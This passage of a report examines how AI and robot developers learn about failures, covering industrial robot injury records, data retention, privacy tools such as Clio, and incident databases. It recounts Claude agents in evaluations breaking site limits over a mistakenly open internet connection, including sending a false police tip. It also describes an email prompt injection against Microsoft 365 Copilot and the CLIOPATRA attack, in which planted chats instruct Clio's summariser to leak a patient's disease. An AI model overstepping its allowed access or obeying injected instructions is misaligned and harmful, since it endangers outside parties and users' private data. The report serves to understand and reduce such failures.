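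*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This limit does not depend on the model behaving better, because a test without web access cannot send a false tip to a real police force. But the model has not changed, and customers give their agents web access because the work requires it.

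The restriction could also make tests less informative. In the four earlier break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary view in August was that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. If tests now take place only on imitation websites, a model may have recognised the imitation whether it behaves well or badly. Anthropic will need other evidence, probably from monitoring real use, to find out whether its agents have stopped submitting forms they should not.

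### Failures at other companies

All four break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. The partner controlled the test environment, where the internet connection had been left open by mistake, and Anthropic had the transcripts showing how Claude used it. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and check the settings before each evaluation. It also asked them to confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model plainly what it may not do, and monitor each run throughout so that they can stop it if the model breaks those limits. These rules are sensible for a small number of expert organisations, and Anthropic can refuse access to those that ignore them. The rules do not apply to ordinary business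 customers, who use models with the safeguards on.

A developer has almost no chance of seeing some of the failures its business customers have. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up a shopper's past orders before giving advice. When the shop's order system is busy and refuses the request, the agent gives generic advice instead. The developer's filters wouldn't flag the answer, because it is polite and harmless. Only the shop could compare the answer with the order and notice that the advice was wrong for that product, and an unhappy shopper would complain to the shop, not the developer.

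Attacks can be just as hard for the customer to notice. Ezell and colleagues also describe how security testers got sensitive information out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies use for office work, by sending an email containing malicious instructions. The user whose information they extracted saw nothing wrong. A company in that position would need Microsoft or an outside researcher to find the weakness, and Microsoft to fix it.

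Responsibility is often shared in less dramatic failures too. Customers using the service incorrectly caused 14.1% of Microsoft's serious incidents, and customers or partner companies carried out 10% of the fixes, for example by rewording their prompts. A deployer therefore needs its own incident process, even a simple one. Someone has to receive complaints about the agent, save the relevant logs before they expire, have the authority to switch the agent off or remove a permission, and know whom to contact at the developer. Otherwise, the shop may refund the customer and close the complaint while the agent keeps giving others the same advice.

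## Factories and warehouses: who learns of an injury or a near miss

In a factory, several organisations each hold part of the evidence about an injury or near miss, and the AI's developer may see very little of it, whereas a chatbot's developer can search its own transcripts for signs of harm. Suppose a robot arm in a car-parts plant uses a learned model to choose which metal casting to grab from a bin and load into a machine. The arm drops a casting, and a worker leans in to pick it up. A laser scanner near the floor detects her legs, and the arm halts a few centimetres from her head. This is a protective stop, which safety equipment triggers automatically, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button.

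### The records of one protective stop

Two computers register the stop. One runs the learned model and plans the arm's movements. The other, a much simpler safety controller, halts the arm when a sensor detects a person. Engineers usually keep the two apart so that a fault in the AI cannot disable the stop. The separation also splits the evidence between them. The safety controller's log would typically show when the scanner detected someone, but not how close her head was. The AI system may have camera images of the moment, but its log might show only that an attempt to load a casting ended early.

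Most other records begin only when somebody gets hurt. The table shows what each record would probably contain at an American plant after the stop, and after a worse event in which the arm breaks the worker's wrist. The integrator is the company that installed the robot and connected it to the plant's other equipment.

| Record | After the stop | After a broken wrist | Does the AI's developer see it? |
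|---|---|---|---|
| AI system's log | An interrupted attempt, perhaps with images | The same | Usually, if the robot sends telemetry |
| Safety controller's log | The time and the sensor involved | The same | Only if someone sends it |
| Integrator's service ticket | Nothing, unless stops become a nuisance | A request to inspect the robot | Only if the integrator suspects the AI |
| Employer's injury log | Nothing | An entry | Not normally |
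| Insurer's file | Nothing | A claim with a short description | Not normally |
| Labour inspectorate's file | Nothing | No immediate report, unless she was admitted to hospital | Not normally |

The developer is therefore most likely to learn about the stop from its own telemetry, where the stop looks like an interruption. If the developer discards interrupted attempts before training, as Cursor once did with invalid tool calls, it also discards the evidence of the stop.

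A developer that kept a record of every protective stop would still have trouble finding this near miss. In most stops, someone has taken a short cut past the robot and the arm halts while they are still two metres away. If people enter the scanner's zone 40 times a day and come close to injury once a month, only about one stop in 1,200 is a near miss. If privacy rules let the developer keep camera images, it could use them to estimate how close each person came. Otherwise the worker or her supervisor would have to report the near miss, and the survey of Chinese nurses suggests that many people in their position would not.

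### Why news of the dropped casting travels further

The developer is much more likely to hear about the capability failure in the same event, the dropped casting. The robot can detect that its gripper is empty. The plant loses production, so a manager has a reason to complain to the integrator, who has a reason to call the developer. After the protective stop, by contrast, the arm restarts, nobody is hurt, and as far as the plant can tell, its safety equipment worked.

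Robot companies also advertise how well their machines do the job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, separate pieces of one type of fabric with a 97% success rate. Another company, PIABOT Robotics, says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the rule of three, that puts its error rate on those tasks below about 1 in 760. The eight-hour run gives almost no evidence about injuries, because even if nobody was hurt, the same rule would exclude only an injury rate above about three per shift.

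Some performance measures could also help track safety. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, Koetsier (2026) interviews the president of Hexagon Robotics, which has a plan with the manufacturer Schaeffler that could eventually put 1,000 humanoids to work. Hexagon cares most about how long a robot takes to complete a task (cycle time) and how often a person has to intervene. Interventions could reveal safety problems, but only if the company records the reason for each one. Otherwise, freeing a stuck robot would count the same as stopping an arm from hitting a colleague.

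The phone-packing robots had a fault about once every 35 robot-hours, but that rate doesn't measure how often people came too close to them. A deployer choosing between two robots would learn more about their safety from the number of protective stops per robot-hour, along with their causes and distances, than from a success rate.

Walden's factory robots can also ask for help, according to Stevens, which quickly shows their developer which tasks they have trouble with. But a robot can ask for help only with a problem it detects. The arm in the car-parts plant had dropped a casting and was reaching for the next one without having detected a problem.

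Counting stops without recording their causes can make a plant more dangerous. A manager who sees 40 stops a day as lost production could have someone shrink the scanner's zone, so that people have to come closer before the arm halts. The number of stops would fall and output would rise. A developer looking only at those two figures would think the robot was working better around people. A similar change of settings led to the pallet accident.

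### Robot injuries in American records

American employers must report amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that require a hospital stay to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched these severe injury reports and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots were involved in 54 accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

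The researchers looked for patterns in the employers' descriptions of what workers were doing and what went wrong, and concluded that robots need collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs. The scanner in the car-parts plant would not meet this requirement, because someone who reached over a bench could put a hand under the robot's arm while her legs stayed outside the scanner's zone. So even a small number of short accounts can yield a useful design lesson, though the researchers also asked for more structured and detailed reports.

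The count of 77 leaves out many incidents. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same reports, explains that they cover only 32 of 54 states and territories. The other 22, including Michigan, a centre of car manufacturing, run their own programmes. A broken wrist that needs no hospital stay falls below the reporting threshold, and employers do not have to report near misses.

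Insurance claims show how many injuries fall below that threshold. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the records of Ohio's state-run insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. They looked for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" and found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each claim, and the team confirmed that 1,076 involved robots. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work.

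Ohio alone had about 54 robot-related claims a year, compared with fewer than ten severe accidents a year in the federal reports. The two datasets cover different years, and the Ohio claims include some injuries that had little to do with how a robot behaved. About a fifth involved overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and another tenth were falls, slips and trips. But contact with objects or equipment hurt 623 workers, or about 31 a year. Suresh and colleagues think the true number is higher, because most very large employers insure themselves and some workers don't file claims for fear of retaliation.

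The claims contain little that would help a developer, and each has a description of only one to three sentences. In 55% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether its power was on. They did not record whether a learned model was in control, and could seldom have determined this from the descriptions. An injury caused by a bad prediction and one caused by a worn cable could therefore look identical in the claims.

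Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number, which would help investigators connect accidents at different plants. For a robot with a learned model, investigators would also need the software version, because two robots with the same model number may behave differently if only one has been updated.

When a temporary worker is injured, the staffing agency may handle the claim while the plant keeps the robot and its logs, so neither company has a full record of the injury. Staffing agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing.

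Researchers often have to find robot injuries by searching old records. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes investigators in Washington State who search injury data and inspectors' reports for keywords, then recommend precautions, such as devices that warn workers when they are too close to a machine. This can produce good advice, but it is slow. The oldest claims in the Ohio study were about 25 years old when the study appeared, and many of the robots had probably been scrapped by then.

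*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines 369 robot accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. It uses records of the type of accident, the part of the body injured and the work procedure to trace the direct cause of each accident back to a root cause. A developer could do more with one account this detailed than with ten entries that record only the injury.

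### Warehouses with and without robots

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In many Amazon warehouses, mobile robots bring shelves to workers, who stand in one place and pick items from them. This saves walking, but it can make workers repeat the same movements faster and for longer.

Amazon and its critics have published conflicting figures on whether its robotic warehouses are safer. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at its other sites. Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off work than its other sites, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren't so sure*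 (2023).

Both sides have an interest in the answer, but both sets of figures could be correct because they cover different years and count different injuries. Robotic sites may also be newer, larger or busier than the others, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the robots' effect.

An academic study offers a way to reconcile some of this. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran analysed data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses (SuchScience, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. The rise was sharpest at busy times, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, whose opinions differed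 clearly between the two kinds of site.

Whether robots reduce total injuries depends on how common each kind of injury was before. If a traditional warehouse has S severe and N non-severe injuries, the total at a robotic one changes by 0.77N − 0.40S, so it falls only if S is more than about 1.9 times N. For example, a traditional site with 20 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year would correspond to a robotic site with 12 severe and about 71 non-severe, which is eight fewer severe injuries and about 31 more non-severe ones. A company and a union could use these figures to make opposing claims about safety, and both would be citing them accurately.

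SuchScience attributes the extra injuries to repetitive work and higher productivity demands. A robot's telemetry doesn't record such injuries, because the robot delivers each shelf on time even as a worker's shoulder slowly gets worse. An update that speeds up deliveries would count as a capability gain and could make the injuries more common. The remedy may be a slower pace or more frequent task changes, neither of which involves retraining the robot.

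Amazon is unusually well placed to find this pattern because it develops its own warehouse robots and employs the people who work beside them. It can compare the robots' pace with the injury log for the same site and week. A warehouse that buys its robots may not have their detailed telemetry, and the developer that has it doesn't have the injury log.

### What the 2025 standard and European law require

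The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and Part 2 covers how integrators build them into a workplace. ISO published the third edition of Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article by a robot maker, says the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

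ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* describes other changes, including a method for testing the maximum force of some robots, rules on cybersecurity and requirements for robots that work alongside people. These should make protective stops more reliable. But the changes The Robot Report lists all concern robot design, rather than who should hear about a stop afterwards. A plant that wants the developer to hear about its near misses will probably have to arrange that itself, for instance in the purchase contract.

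European law will require more records. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its main provisions on records and follow-up are these:

- Machines must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.
- Machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself must record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and keep the data for one year.
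- Machines must collect evidence of changes to their software or its configuration.
- Manufacturers must act at once if they have reason to believe a machine breaks the rules, and must tell the authorities if it puts people at risk.

The rule on software changes could have helped investigators of the pallet accident learn who freed the area and when. The one-year record would clearly cover a camera system that uses learned software to decide whether a person is nearby. It is less clear that it would cover the car-parts plant, where a laser scanner and a simple controller made that decision and the learned model only chose castings.

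Under the same law, both logs exist "exclusively" to show the authorities, on request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. Lawyers may disagree about whether this stops a manufacturer from studying the logs for its own purposes or only limits the purpose for which it must keep them. Either way, the provision does not require anyone to look for near misses in the logs.

Keeping decision data for one year is also short for studying rare harm. It would take 1,000 days to show that an update had halved the imaginary warehouse fleet's injury rate. By then, a developer that kept the data for only the required year would have lost the records of most injuries in its test.

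A protective stop that works does not normally trigger the duty to notify the authorities, because the machine has done what the law requires. Manufacturers have to keep a register of complaints only "if necessary". The law also requires governments to supply information every five years about accidents and serious "close calls", which the European Commission uses to decide which categories of machine need stricter checks before sale. This reporting could eventually improve the rules for a whole class of robots, but it is far too slow to correct a particular model.

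The European Union changed the law again in July 2026, before the Machinery Regulation had started to apply. It removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, including requirements for logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Developers may get a clear duty to follow up harm, but factories will probably install many robots before then.

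### Why factories may still be good places to learn

Despite these gaps, it may be easier to learn from harm in a factory than on a city street. A fixed robot can strike people only within its reach, so engineers know where to put the fence and the scanner. Fixed robots accounted for 87% of the Ohio claims. They usually repeat a known task, so an engineer can recreate an accident and test a fix the same day. The employer can also count robot-hours, inspect the machine and talk to the injured worker, all in one building.

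The first American standard for industrial robots dates from the 1980s, and later editions added formal risk assessments and guidance on working alongside robots. Robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and claims for more than a week off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think better standards and technology contributed. But they lacked the employee counts needed to calculate rates, and Ohio lost many factory jobs over those years, so some of the fall may reflect fewer people at work.

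Robots can also take over dangerous jobs. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, in which an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. If that estimate is right, removing people from heavy or hazardous work can easily prevent more harm than the robots cause. An employer would not need a learned model or a rapid feedback loop to get that benefit.

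Much of this experience comes from robots that did one job in one place, but developers now want to sell robots that can change tasks and locations. Hexagon's president told Koetsier that he wants a fleet that can move around a factory as demand changes. Walden's co-founder, quoted by Stevens, says its machines keep adapting so that customers can change their minds and improve how they work. Each new task can change the robot's speed, its reach and the people around it, so a year of moving boxes without an accident may be weak evidence that the robot can safely carry car parts down an aisle.

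The difference may already show in the injury records. Mobile robots were involved in 6% of the Ohio claims but 30% of the accidents in the federal severe injury reports, which cover later years. Part of the gap may be due to the higher threshold for a federal report, since a heavy vehicle that runs over a foot is likely to put someone in hospital. Plants could still use their long experience with fixed robots if they treated each new task as a new machine, with its own risk assessment and near-miss count. That would take time, and much of the appeal of a general-purpose robot is that it can start a new job quickly.

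## What privacy rules let developers keep and read

Camera images from the car-parts plant could help the developer find near misses, but only if it is allowed to keep the images and have someone look at them. Contracts, privacy settings and laws all limit what it can keep and view. Some of these limits prevent a developer from training on data but still let it check the data for harm, while others restrict both.

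| Limit | Can the developer use the data to improve capability? | Can the developer look for harm in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Business contract that bars training | Only if the customer agrees | Yes, for a limited time |
| Zero-retention agreement | No | Mostly only while it processes the request |
| Consumer opt-out from training | No | Yes, especially if a filter flags the chat |
| Data protection law | Yes, within limits if the data identifies people | Yes, but the limits apply more often because harm involves people |
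| Confidentiality of production data | Only what the deployer agrees to share | Only what the deployer agrees to share |
| Rules on monitoring workers | Yes, with limits on recording people at work | Yes, with limits on recording how close people came to harm |

### Contracts and opt-outs

Companies that pay for AI models usually don't want the developer to train on their documents and code. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic makes a similar promise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A developer could not run a training cycle like Cursor's on the data of customers who refused permission.

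These contracts leave more room for safety work. Businesses often reach a model through an API, which connects it to their own software. Anthropic normally deletes API text within 30 days but can keep it longer if a filter flags it, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Sidhu and colleagues found that Google's policies for its Gemini API provide for both automated and manual checks for violations. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that qualifying organisations can choose how long OpenAI keeps their data.

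Consumers have less protection by default. Anthropic used to train on people's chats only if they opted in, but since September 2025 it has been able to do so unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Opting out keeps a user's chats out of future training runs, but Anthropic may still use flagged chats to improve its internal safety models. The opt-out therefore restricts data for improving capability much more than data for improving safety.

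The periods below come from Anthropic's business terms and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumers.

| What Anthropic keeps | For how long |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API text | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chats, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, with identifying details removed |
| Feedback such as a thumbs-down, with related data | 5 years |
| Text that a filter flags as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
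| The filter's scores for that text | Up to 7 years |

After two years, Anthropic could use the scores to count the conversations its filters had flagged, but it would normally no longer have the text it needed to find out what went wrong.

The longer periods for flagged text also help only with harm that a filter recognises. The shop's customer-service agent broke no usage policy when it gave generic advice. If a shopper complained six weeks later, the developer would probably have already deleted the conversation, and only the shop might still have a copy.

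### Zero retention

Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer processes a request and then discards the prompt and the answer. Instant filters can still block a dangerous request, but the developer cannot train on the text or reread it after a complaint. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a full investigation. They suggest developers be strict about who gets such agreements, which could at least reduce misuse.

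OpenAI makes an exception for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, which it keeps because the law requires it to report them. Anthropic's zero-retention terms for Claude Code, its coding agent, also let the company keep text when needed to obey the law or combat misuse.

Zero retention makes it hard to detect misuse spread across several innocent-looking requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

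On 9 June 2026 Anthropic therefore began requiring business customers to let it keep text from its most capable models for 30 days, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. Axios reports that Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI did not follow, and ten weeks later it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective.

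In September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software searches them. Alerts go to the customer, who must also find people to read them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Instant filters still run for these customers, but the exemption temporarily reopens the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

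Both systems could detect misuse while keeping text private, but developers would learn less from them about failures. If an agent deletes a customer's database, a category and a severity level will not show whether the scaffolding lost a warning or the model failed to act on it. The developer has to ask the customer for the logs.

It also matters who gets the alert. A bank will probably act quickly if it learns that a thief is using its credentials. But if the bank's own managers are misusing the model, an alert that goes only to the bank may achieve nothing. The brief notice that OpenAI receives at least gives it a reason to consider suspending the account.

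### People and secrets in the workplace

Data protection law applies regardless of what the customer's contract allows. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. It must have a specific purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and keep the information no longer than necessary.

In a factory, privacy rules affect safety data more than capability data. A record of a gripper missing a metal casting might not involve a person, so the GDPR may not apply to it. A record of a near miss often shows a person, and an injury record contains health information, which the law protects more strictly. The difference is smaller for chatbots, because people put personal details into all kinds of conversations.

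The duty to collect only what is necessary is hard to apply in safety work, because nobody knows in advance which details will explain an accident. Sidhu and colleagues say that collecting less can make it impossible to trace what happened, while collecting more increases the risk to privacy. The GDPR sets no general limit in days on how long data can be kept. The warehouse developer could argue that it needs injury records for its whole 1,000-day test, but it would have to justify keeping them.

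Deployers also have trade secrets to protect. Camera images from the car-parts plant might show an unreleased part or how the production line works, so the plant may forbid the developer to take any images off site. That would block both capability data and safety signals. If the plant makes an exception, it will more likely be for failed grasps, because it wants fewer dropped castings. It has less to gain from sharing a record of a near miss, which a lawyer might later use against it.

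Some countries also limit how employers monitor workers. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because refusing an employer can be risky.

Privacy rules can restrict the data used to improve capability, including recordings of people doing jobs that robots are meant to learn. They are a bigger obstacle to studying near misses, because an image of a worker close to a robot arm may also show that she took a shortcut. Workers have good reason to worry that managers will use safety cameras to identify slow workers. An agreement that bars managers from using the images for discipline could produce better evidence than an unlimited right to record, because people who fear punishment may avoid the camera and stop reporting near misses.

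### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. The developer then usually receives no telemetry unless it also offers the model as an online service. It cannot see when downloaded copies fail tasks or give harmful answers, close the account of someone who misuses one, or make people replace an old copy with a safer one.

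The company running the copy may get the data instead. For example, Cursor improves Composer using its customers' reactions, but what it learns does not automatically reach Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made the underlying Kimi model, or other Kimi users. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep patients' records in the building, but it has to find and diagnose failures itself.

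Some developers try to make a model's output traceable after it leaves their control. Sidhu and colleagues report that Nvidia's safety framework describes watermarks that models add to their output as they generate it. Of the 11 developers they surveyed, only Nvidia and Microsoft explicitly described a way to trace output or monitor applications that other companies build. A watermark might show that a fake image came from a certain model, but not what the user asked for or which safeguard failed.

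### How Clio studies conversations without a reader

Developers can learn a lot from conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic does this with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Summarise.** A language model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out private details. A mother's question about her son's medicine might become "asks about the right dose for a child".
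2. **Group.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** Another model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description. A final check removes any description that still contains private information.

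Clio identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The researchers audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

The third step is a problem for safety. If four parents receive the same dangerous advice about a medicine, their conversations may form a group too small for Clio to keep. Or the conversations may end up in a large group about children's health whose description doesn't mention the mistake.

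Anthropic therefore uses a different version for safety work. It has no minimum group size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this version to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to abuse the service, so Anthropic removed them. The company also found that its filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs.

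Anthropic got these results by removing some of the ordinary version's privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even then, Clio detects patterns across many conversations and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Mistakes are also harder to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR study Claude's users through the ordinary version. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. If a poorly worded question produced misleading categories, they couldn't check them against the text. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations.

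### How an attacker could get past Clio

The minimum group size does not always protect people either. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio filled with artificial medical chats and real chats from a public collection. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the patient's disease.

Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 copies of a chat written to resemble the patient's. Clio discards a group of only these copies, but if the patient's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The fake chats also instruct the model that writes the description to reveal the disease. The attack worked in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker was almost never wrong when confident of the answer.

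Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. An outside audit of the 2026 research project failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test for their attack, and that the attack has become more realistic now that Anthropic publishes some of Clio's results. They argue that developers need a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and point out that Urania, a different system for analysing chats, offers one.

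### Differential privacy and the count of five

Differential privacy is the best-known guarantee of this kind. It works by adding random noise to a result so that the result reveals very little about whether any particular person's data was used.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one includes a certain person. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set of possible results S,

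P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. If ε = 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one person's data can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

To protect a count, a developer can add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. If each person can change the count by at most 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε. For ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the noise will be between −30 and 30 95% of the time.

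Suppose 50,000 users asked a coding agent to fix a bug last month, and the agent deleted five users' files. The noisy count of bug fixes will probably be between 49,970 and 50,030, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. The noisy count of deletions will probably be between −25 and 35, which is useless. If the developer investigates only when this count is above 23, it will have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month with no deletions, and only an 8% chance of investigating in a month with five.

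The developer could choose a weaker guarantee. With ε = 1 the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and five deletions would usually stand out, but one person's data could then make a result 2.7 times as likely. Averaging repeated counts to reduce the noise also weakens the guarantee, because ten counts of the same people at ε = 0.1 can reveal as much as one count at ε = 1.

Waiting can help if the harm continues. If the agent deletes the files of five more users every month, a single count after two years will be about 120, far above the noise. But one detailed complaint could have revealed the problem in a day, and a disaster that happens only once will never stand out from the noise.

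Both Clio and differential privacy protect people by hiding what is unusual about them. This leaves common capability failures visible but often hides rare harm. In the imaginary warehouse, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hardly change the daily count of 20,000 failed picks, but it would obscure the yearly count of roughly seven injuries.

### How to keep the rare cases, and what it costs

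Developers can keep more data about harm without keeping everything, for example by deleting most records quickly but keeping those that trigger an alert, as Anthropic does with flagged text. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as agents that help with financial decisions.

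False alarms make targeted retention less private than it sounds. The chatbot filter described earlier wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless conversations a day. If the developer kept each one for two years, it would be storing about 7.3 million at any time. Keeping only those that a second classifier also flagged would reduce that to about 73,000, but the developer would lose some real cases.

Targeted retention also loses whatever the filter missed. Anthropic discovered the January break-in about seven months later because it still had the test transcripts. If a customer's agent had done the same without triggering an alert, a 30-day rule would have erased the developer's copy long before anyone looked.

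Developers can also ask the people involved for permission. A user who complains can attach the conversation, and OpenAI's zero-retention customers can choose to share text when they appeal against a decision or help with an investigation. This can give the developer the details it needs to find a cause. But people can report only harm they notice, and a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing failure to itself. The record may also expose someone who did not agree to share it, such as a relative whose illness a user describes in a chat.

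A robot can also check its own data and send only the result. The computer in the car-parts plant could measure how close each person came to the arm and report that distance, the arm's speed and the software version, without sending any images. But the developer has to decide in advance what to measure, and cannot go back to look for a danger it had not thought of.

On-device checks also produce false alarms. Only about one in 1,200 of the plant's protective stops is a near miss. A check that caught that one but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 12 false alarms for each real one, and the developer could not tell them apart without images. The plant could keep the images on site for a month and have its safety officer review the 13 flagged stops. The review would take less than an hour, but someone would have to do it every month and send the developer the results.

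A developer can keep sensitive records but tightly control who reads them. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read text in the 30-day logs from its most capable models only in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. It records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose letting outside investigators examine the system on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection.

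Controlled access is slow and expensive. Anthropic found its research project hard to run at scale even though the outsiders never saw any conversations. Customers also have to trust the developer to enforce its own rules. Investigators who arrive after the developer has deleted its logs will depend on whatever the customer has kept.

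## Sharing failures beyond one company: databases, reporting duties and liability

Even if a developer keeps its logs, finds the cause of a failure and fixes it, every other developer can still make the same mistake. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins only after OpenAI published a detailed account of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Few failures are described publicly in such detail. Outsiders learn about most others from news stories, if at all, and volunteers and researchers collect these stories in public databases. Europe and some American states now require developers to report the most serious failures, but mainly to governments rather than to other developers.

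### Where the databases get their cases

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) both take suggestions from the public. Wei and Heim explain that both filter these submissions and publish the result. AIAAIC has a wider scope that includes algorithms and automation, so it could include the pallet accident even if the vehicle used no machine learning. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically and uses language models to sort the results.

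The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, mainly adds analysis to the AI Incident Database. The researchers use a language model to classify the database's cases by type of risk and severity of harm, which makes the cases easier to compare. But harms missing from the database are also missing from the tracker, and adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

Each incident in the AI Incident Database is based on one or more reports, usually news articles, which human editors group together. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline gave the number of workers treated as 54 and another gave the number sent to hospital as 24, so an editor had to recognise that both described the same accident. Russo and colleagues built a program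 that suggests such matches by comparing a new report's text with existing incidents. It could help editors keep up with new reports, but it can't supply facts that no journalist had, such as which software the robot was running.

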